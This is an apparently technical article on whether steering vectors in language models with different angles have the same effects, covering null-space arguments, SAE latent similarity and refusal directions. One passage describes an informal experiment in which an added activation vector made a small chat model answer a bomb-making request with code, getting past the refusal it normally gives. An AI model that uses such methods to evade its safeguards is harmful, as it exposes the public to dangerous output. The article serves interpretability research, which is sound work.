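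Sinii and colleagues found similar evidence by moving sets of steering vectors, unchanged, between versions of Qwen2.5 that share a base model. Vectors from the 1.5-billion-parameter base model gave its chat version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter family, however, vectors from the mathematics version made the chat version worse.

The skip connection also makes a low cosine hard to interpret. Suppose that v has length 1 and stays fully in the stream, but later layers respond to it by adding a perpendicular vector of length 3. The total shift then has a cosine of only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 with v. To find out how much of v remains, a researcher can calculate

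(Δ · v) / (v · v)

where Δ is the average shift after adding v. This is 1 in the example, because nothing has removed v, and it would be 0 if a later layer had cancelled it. The two cosines in the reasoning study don't include this comparison, since neither involves the vector that the researchers originally added.

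## Steering vectors that differ in angle but not in effect

Two steering vectors at the same layer can have a low cosine similarity and still have the same effect on the model's output. If later layers respond to only part of a vector, vectors that share this part will have the same effect, however much they differ elsewhere. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is normally the case. They conclude that steering experiments alone can't show that a vector is the model's direction for honesty or formality, because infinitely many other vectors would have produced the same output.

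### The null-space argument

Let J be the Jacobian of the model's output scores with respect to the activation at the steered layer, with one score for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a small multiple a·v changes the scores by approximately aJv. If v₀ is a vector with Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, to this approximation. The vectors with Jv₀ = 0 form the null space of J. If v and v₀ are perpendicular and have length 1, the cosine between v and v + b·v₀ is 1/√(1 + b²), which is 0.71 for b = 1 and 0.10 for b = 10. Equivalent vectors can therefore be almost perpendicular.

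The algebra is correct, but J depends on the prompt. Two vectors that are equivalent on every prompt must differ by a vector that lies in J's null space for every prompt, and the proof doesn't show that such a shared null space exists. In both models that Venkatesh and Kurapath study, J has more than 100,000 rows and only 4,096 or 2,048 columns, so its shape doesn't guarantee a null space. The normalisation before the output step creates at least one null direction for each prompt, because lengthening the final activation leaves the scores unchanged, but that direction can differ between prompts.

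Venkatesh and Kurapath rely instead on directions with very small effects. To estimate how many there are, they collect activations on 200 prompts and count the singular values of the covariance matrix above 0.01. They find 57 to 63 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B, and treat the remaining dimensions as inert. But if they collected one activation per prompt, the activations span at most 200 dimensions, so this method would label at least 95% of Llama's dimensions inert regardless of their effect on the model's output.

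Covariance also measures how much the activations vary, not how the output responds. The outlier coordinates in GPT-2's last layer vary a lot but barely affect its predictions. A coordinate that hardly varies over 200 prompts could still have a large effect on the output when a researcher changes it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't directly checked whether their inert dimensions match the null space of J.

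### Five traits in two models

The researchers also tested equivalence by steering. For each of five traits, they computed a difference-in-means vector at the middle layer from 50 pairs of prompts. Classifiers then scored the steered text for the trait. The researchers compared two vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between the mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and counted them as equivalent if d was between −0.2 and 0.2.

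In one test, they added a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector. The effect size averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen over ten random vectors. In another test, they replaced the steering vector with the first principal component of the activations on the same prompts. The table gives seven of the ten results.

| Trait and model | Cosine between the two vectors | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
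| Sentiment, Llama | −0.54 | 0.19 |
| Agreeableness, Llama | −0.33 | −0.07 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | −0.32 | −0.10 |
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Formality, Llama | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Politeness, Qwen | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Politeness, Llama | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The cosines for all ten range from −0.54 to 0.32, and no effect size exceeds 0.27. Two results are slightly above the researchers' threshold.

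The test with a perpendicular addition is less demanding than it sounds, because the new vector still contains all of v. If the added vector is as long as v, the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.71. The cosine may have been higher in this test, since the researchers describe the addition as a unit vector and v as an unscaled difference in means. It would be 0.98 if v had length 5. Even if v were the model's only formality direction, adding a perpendicular vector wouldn't change its effect on formality, so the result doesn't distinguish one formality direction from many.

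These additions change the output scores, so they are not in the null space. For this comparison, Venkatesh and Kurapath gave the addition the same length as v and measured the Euclidean distance between the next-token scores.

| Trait and model | Distance caused by steering with v | Further distance caused by the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Formality, Qwen | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 113.1 | 118.2 |
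| Agreeableness, Qwen | 75.7 | 64.6 |
| Formality, Llama | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Politeness, Llama | 116.9 | 98.7 |

If the addition were in the null space, it would not move the scores at all. Instead, across all five traits, it moves them 85% to 105% as far as steering does in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. The two vectors therefore have different effects on the output, even though they may lead to equally formal text.

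The researchers see support for equivalence in a ratio. They divide the distance caused by the addition by the distance between steering with v and steering with a random vector of the same length, and get 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing v with a random vector removes the effect of v as well as adding a new one. If the two effects have sizes b and p and are perpendicular, the distance is √(b² + p²), so the ratio is

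p / √(b² + p²)

which is below 1 however disruptive the addition is. For formality in Qwen, √(43.7² + 40.9²) = 59.9, close to the measured distance of 57.8.

### Did the vectors beat no steering?

A small difference between the outputs of two steering vectors is evidence that they have the same effect only if unsteered output differs from both by more. Suppose steering raises a formality score from 0.50 to 0.54, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. Cohen's d is then 0.16, and the same threshold would count steered and unsteered output as equivalent.

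Venkatesh and Kurapath say their vectors reliably shift behaviour as intended, and they plot trait scores for steering strengths from 0 to 3. But their equivalence tests compare steered outputs only with each other. Some of the results would be easier to explain if steering had little effect on the traits.

One reason for doubt is that the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If v₂ is the first principal component, so is −v₂. Unless the researchers chose the sign by another rule, about half of the components that affect a trait should push it the wrong way. Yet in Llama, the component for sentiment has a cosine of −0.54 with the difference-in-means vector and an effect size of only 0.19 relative to that vector. Two effective vectors might produce this result, but so would two vectors that barely change sentiment.

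The output scores also suggest weak steering in Qwen. A distance of 43.7 over about 152,000 tokens works out to a typical change of 0.11 per token's score, which alters that token's odds by about 12%. This isn't conclusive, because the change could be concentrated in a few relevant tokens.

With 100 prompts in each condition and independent scores, sampling noise alone would produce an average absolute d of about 0.11 between two conditions with identical effects. The observed 0.12 and 0.13 are therefore about what we would expect if the addition had no effect on the traits. This supports equivalence only if v itself works.

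Other results give less support for equivalent effects. With 50 random additions, the mean absolute effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.24 to 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In another experiment, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to higher variance in the classifier scores for these traits. However, Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance makes d smaller for a given difference in means.

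A more informative measure is the share of the steering effect that the second vector reproduces:

(s(v′) − s(0)) / (s(v) − s(0))

Here s is the mean trait score and s(0) is the score without steering. The share is 1 if v′ works as well as v and 0 if v′ has no effect. If steering with v hardly changes the score, the denominator is close to zero, which shows that the experiment can't test whether v and v′ are equivalent.

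### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors that produce code

An informal experiment in 2024 gave stronger evidence on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model with 2,048 coordinates per activation. The researcher began with a vector of length 7 that, added at layer 8, made the model answer in Python code. It did so even for a request for bomb-making instructions, which the model normally refuses. The researcher then searched for perpendicular vectors with the same effect:

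1. Start with a new vector and add it at layer 8.
2. Adjust it by gradient descent so that the activations at layer 16, averaged over the tokens of a prompt, match those that the original vector produces.
3. After each adjustment, remove any component along the vectors already found.
4. Store the result and repeat.

Each new vector is perpendicular to all earlier ones, apart from rounding errors. Until about the 700th vector, the predicted next-token probabilities were almost the same as with the original. Most vectors up to the high 800s still produced code, although some gave JavaScript instead of Python. After roughly the 1,030th, most led to refusals or to unsafe answers without code, and after the 1,300th almost all led to refusals. The search found 1,558 vectors before their lengths fell towards zero.

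Unlike in the trait experiments, the early vectors here clearly have an effect, since the unsteered model refuses and the steered model writes code. The researcher also reports that the effect carries over to other prompts.

The new vectors, however, had a length of about 20, almost three times that of the original. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, the model refused as usual, so the new and original vectors are not equivalent at the same length. Comparing only their angles would not show this difference.

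### Why one code direction isn't enough

The simplest explanation is that the model has one true code direction and every working vector has a modest component along it. For any set of perpendicular vectors, the squares of their cosines with a given direction add up to at most 1. If each has a cosine of 0.3, there can be at most 1/0.3² ≈ 11 of them. With 800 vectors, the cosines can all be equal only if they are no larger than

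1/√800 ≈ 0.035

At length 20, this leaves a component of at most 0.71 along the code direction.

A component this small might be enough, but then the original vector should still work when it is much shorter. Suppose its cosine with the code direction is 0.5, which gives it a component of 3.5. The other 800 can then have components of about 0.61 each. If these are sufficient, the original should still produce code at about a sixth of its length, which could be tested by shortening it.

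Averaging several working vectors also tests whether only the component along the code direction matters. If each vector has the same component along that direction, so does their average, while the perpendicular parts partly cancel. The average should then work as well as the individual vectors if only the shared component matters. However, the average of the first 20 vectors produced a refusal, and the average of the first three produced an unsafe answer without code.

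Averaging k perpendicular vectors of equal length divides the length by √k, so the average of 20 vectors of length 20 has a length of about 4.5. After a reader pointed this out, the researcher scaled the averages back up, and steering with them produced code. A vector's effect therefore depends on its overall length as well as its component along a single direction.

These results would fit an effect that depends on a vector's total length within a large subspace. Short vectors and unscaled averages would fail, while rescaled averages would work. Long enough random vectors should also work. If the subspace had 800 of the 2,048 dimensions, a random vector would have about 62% of its length inside it, so a length of 32 should be enough. Without testing random vectors of that length, we can't tell whether the search found special directions or mainly found vectors that were long enough.

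The researcher and several readers proposed other explanations:

- The model may store a common concept such as code in several directions, so that it can combine the concept with many others. The researcher expected fewer equivalents for rarer behaviours, and the predicted probabilities at first seemed to confirm this. A closer look at the outputs suggested about 800 for the rarer behaviours too.
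- Each vector may promote a different token that often occurs in code. Once the model produces such a token, it continues with code by itself. Many perpendicular vectors could then lead to similar text without representing the same concept.
- The search may exploit pushes that never occur in normal activations. Recording the activations while the model writes code without steering would show whether they vary along these vectors.

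More than one of the explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. It shows that perpendicular vectors can produce the same kind of output, but it doesn't show that the model has 800 representations of code.

### Directions, activation patterns and effects

The opposite problem is that two nearly parallel vectors can have different effects. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, examine both cases for latents, the learned components of a sparse autoencoder. Latent j has a direction d_j of length 1 and an activation h_j(x), which is zero or positive and gives its strength for input x. They define three similarities between latents j and k:

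- Decoder similarity is the cosine between the directions, d_j · d_k.
- Activation similarity measures whether the latents are active on the same inputs: mean(h_j h_k) / √(mean(h_j²) × mean(h_k²)).
- Causal similarity compares what happens when a researcher removes each latent's contribution. If F gives the model's output from the activation a, the change is e_j = F(a − h_j d_j) − F(a), and the similarity is mean(e_j · e_k) / √(mean‖e_j‖² × mean‖e_k‖²).

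Decoder similarity does not constrain activation similarity, or vice versa. Two latents can have the same direction while one is active only for weak signals and the other only for strong ones, which gives a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. Two latents with perpendicular directions can also always be equally active, which gives a decoder similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

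If contributions are small and J is the same for every input, causal similarity has a simple form:

causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(Jd_j, Jd_k)

It therefore cannot exceed activation similarity. The second factor compares the directions after the later layers have acted on them, and it can be 1 even when d_j and d_k are perpendicular.

Suvorikova and colleagues also construct a case in which nearly parallel directions have opposite effects. Vectors along (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98. If later layers ignore the first coordinate, the effect depends only on the second, which has opposite signs in the two vectors. Outlier dimensions make this example relevant to real models, but it is mathematical and doesn't show how often such pairs occur.

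The researchers measured how much decoder and activation similarity disagree in TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories. They trained five autoencoders with 64 latents each on the same data but from different starting weights. Only about 1% of latents had a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 with a latent in another autoencoder. For activation similarity, the share was 29% on stories about families and 31% on stories about animals.

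A threshold of 0.7 is easier to reach for activation similarity than for decoder similarity. Each autoencoder activates 16 of its 64 latents on each token, so a latent is active on a quarter of tokens on average. Two unrelated latents that are each active a quarter of the time, always at the same strength, would have an activation similarity of 0.25, while the cosine similarity of random directions averages 0. Subtracting the mean activations lowers the average activation similarity of the best one-to-one matches from 0.57 to 0.48. Still, the best decoder match averages only 0.44, and the best of 64 random directions in this 64-dimensional space would reach about 0.3. Many latents therefore have a counterpart that responds to similar text but has a quite different decoder direction.

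### A cosine weighted by downstream effect

For steering vectors, activation similarity doesn't enter the comparison, because the researcher adds the vector to every text. What remains is the angle between the effects. To measure it, a researcher can take the cosine with the average of JᵀJ over many texts as the inner product M:

cos_M(u, v) = uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu × vᵀMv)

The numerator is the average dot product of the score changes Ju and Jv, and uᵀMu is the average squared size of the change that u causes. The measure is therefore 1 when small pushes along u and v always change the scores in the same way, up to a constant factor.

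Suppose there are two coordinates, and the output responds to the first with weight 1 and to the second with weight 0.1. M is then diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01.

| Vectors | Ordinary cosine | Effect-weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 3) | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| (1, 3) and (−1, 3) | 0.80 | −0.83 |

The vectors in the top row look different but have almost the same effect, while those in the bottom row look similar and have nearly opposite effects.

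Instead of computing M, a researcher can push each text's activation slightly along u and, separately, along v, record the two changes in the scores, and average the dot product of these changes over the texts. This measurement also tests the null-space argument better than counting the activations' dimensions does, because uᵀMu is zero exactly when u has no first-order effect on the scores for any of the texts.

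The raw scores are not ideal as the output, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the average change over the vocabulary removes this. At the final activation, before any further non-linear step, the result is the causal inner product of Park and colleagues. That measure still gives rare tokens as much weight as likely ones. If p is the vector of predicted probabilities, using

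M = average of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

weights the tokens by probability. Then ½uᵀMu approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much a small push along u changes the prediction.

The effect-weighted cosine leaves out several things that matter in steering:

- It ignores strength. One vector may need ten times the length of another for the same effect, so uᵀMu and vᵀMv belong beside the cosine.
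- It describes small pushes. As Suvorikova and colleagues point out, the effect of a larger one can be arbitrarily far from this approximation.
- It averages over texts, so it can hide differences between them, as an averaged Jacobian can.
- It usually covers only the next token, while a small change there can alter everything that follows.

The effect-weighted cosine also needs its own chance baseline, which depends on the effective dimension of M. If only a few directions have large effects and the effective dimension is 10, unrelated vectors will have effect-weighted cosines of about ±0.3.

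### Two refusal directions in a small model

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares directions by their effects at several steering strengths. When asked about events after its training data ends, Qwen3-1.7B sometimes refuses, usually with a phrase beginning "As of my knowledge cutoff", and sometimes invents an answer. Kazei used three methods to find directions that turn invented answers into refusals: a linear probe, a latent of a sparse autoencoder, and direct optimisation of a vector to promote the words that open refusals.

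The probe's direction and the latent's direction have a cosine of 0.25, while cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of 0.022. Kazei added each direction once, after the last layer and at the last token of the prompt. For 201 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the table shows how often this changed the first word of the reply to one that typically opens a refusal.

| Length of the push relative to the activation | Probe | Latent | Optimised vector |
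|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 22% | 40% | 54% |
| 0.30 | 35% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.46 | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.91 | 92% | 100% | 100% |

At moderate steering strengths, the probe's direction has a much weaker effect than the other two. The three look equivalent only when steering is strong enough for all of them to approach 100%.

The complete replies agree more closely. A judge model classified 30% of them as refusals with the probe's direction at 0.91 times the activation's length, and also 30% with the latent's direction at half that strength. Making the reply start with "As", without changing any activations, gave 37%. This explains why vectors with different angles can have the same final effect. They influence the rest of the reply mainly through its first word, and any method that produces this word has similar consequences. However, these rates come from only 30 questions. The 95% interval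 for 9 refusals in 30 replies is 15% to 49%, so the true rates could differ considerably.

Kazei also ran the controls needed to claim equivalence. Without steering, none of the 30 replies was a refusal, and steering with random directions of the same length produced refusals in at most 13% of replies. Both refusal directions therefore have a real effect.

The directions also have different side effects. On questions the model had answered correctly, pushing the activation by about 0.3 times its length left 87% of the answers correct with the probe's direction, 60% with the latent's and 50% with the optimised vector. The probe's direction also strengthened another latent associated with hedging, which strong pushes along the first latent's direction suppressed. Whether the directions are equivalent therefore depends on whether one compares refusals, correct answers or the model's internal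 state.

Similar accuracy as a classifier doesn't guarantee similar steering effects either. Kazei trained another probe on the activations before the final normalisation. It separated refusals from invented answers with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for the original probe, and the two directions had a cosine of 0.49. But steering with the new direction at 0.91 times the activation's length changed the first word to a refusal opening in 41% of cases, compared with 92% for the original.

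### When to measure the effect and when to measure the angle

To show that two steering vectors have the same effect, researchers have to test how each one changes the model's behaviour. They have to compare both vectors with no steering and with random vectors, over a range of strengths, and measure side effects as well as the intended effect. The effect-weighted cosine can suggest which pairs to test, but neither it nor the ordinary cosine can replace the experiment.

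Comparing what two directions u and v measure in the activations requires a different metric. The correlation between the activations' projections onto u and v is the cosine between u and v, with the activation covariance as the inner product. This correlation can be high when the ordinary cosine is low. It doesn't involve J, so it can't be used to compare the effects of steering.

The ordinary angle between two directions determines how much of one remains after the other is deleted. Deleting a direction u of length 1 from an activation h gives h − (u · h)u. Deleting u from another vector v of length 1 leaves a vector of length √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between u and v. For the two refusal directions, c = 0.25, so 97% of the length remains, even though adding either one can make the model refuse. Deleting one of the perpendicular code vectors leaves all the others unchanged.

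We still need an experiment to learn how deleting the direction u affects the model's behaviour, because the effect depends on how strongly the activations point along u and on how later layers respond. The angle between a vector and u is enough to show that the vector lies mostly outside the deleted direction, which no steering result could show.
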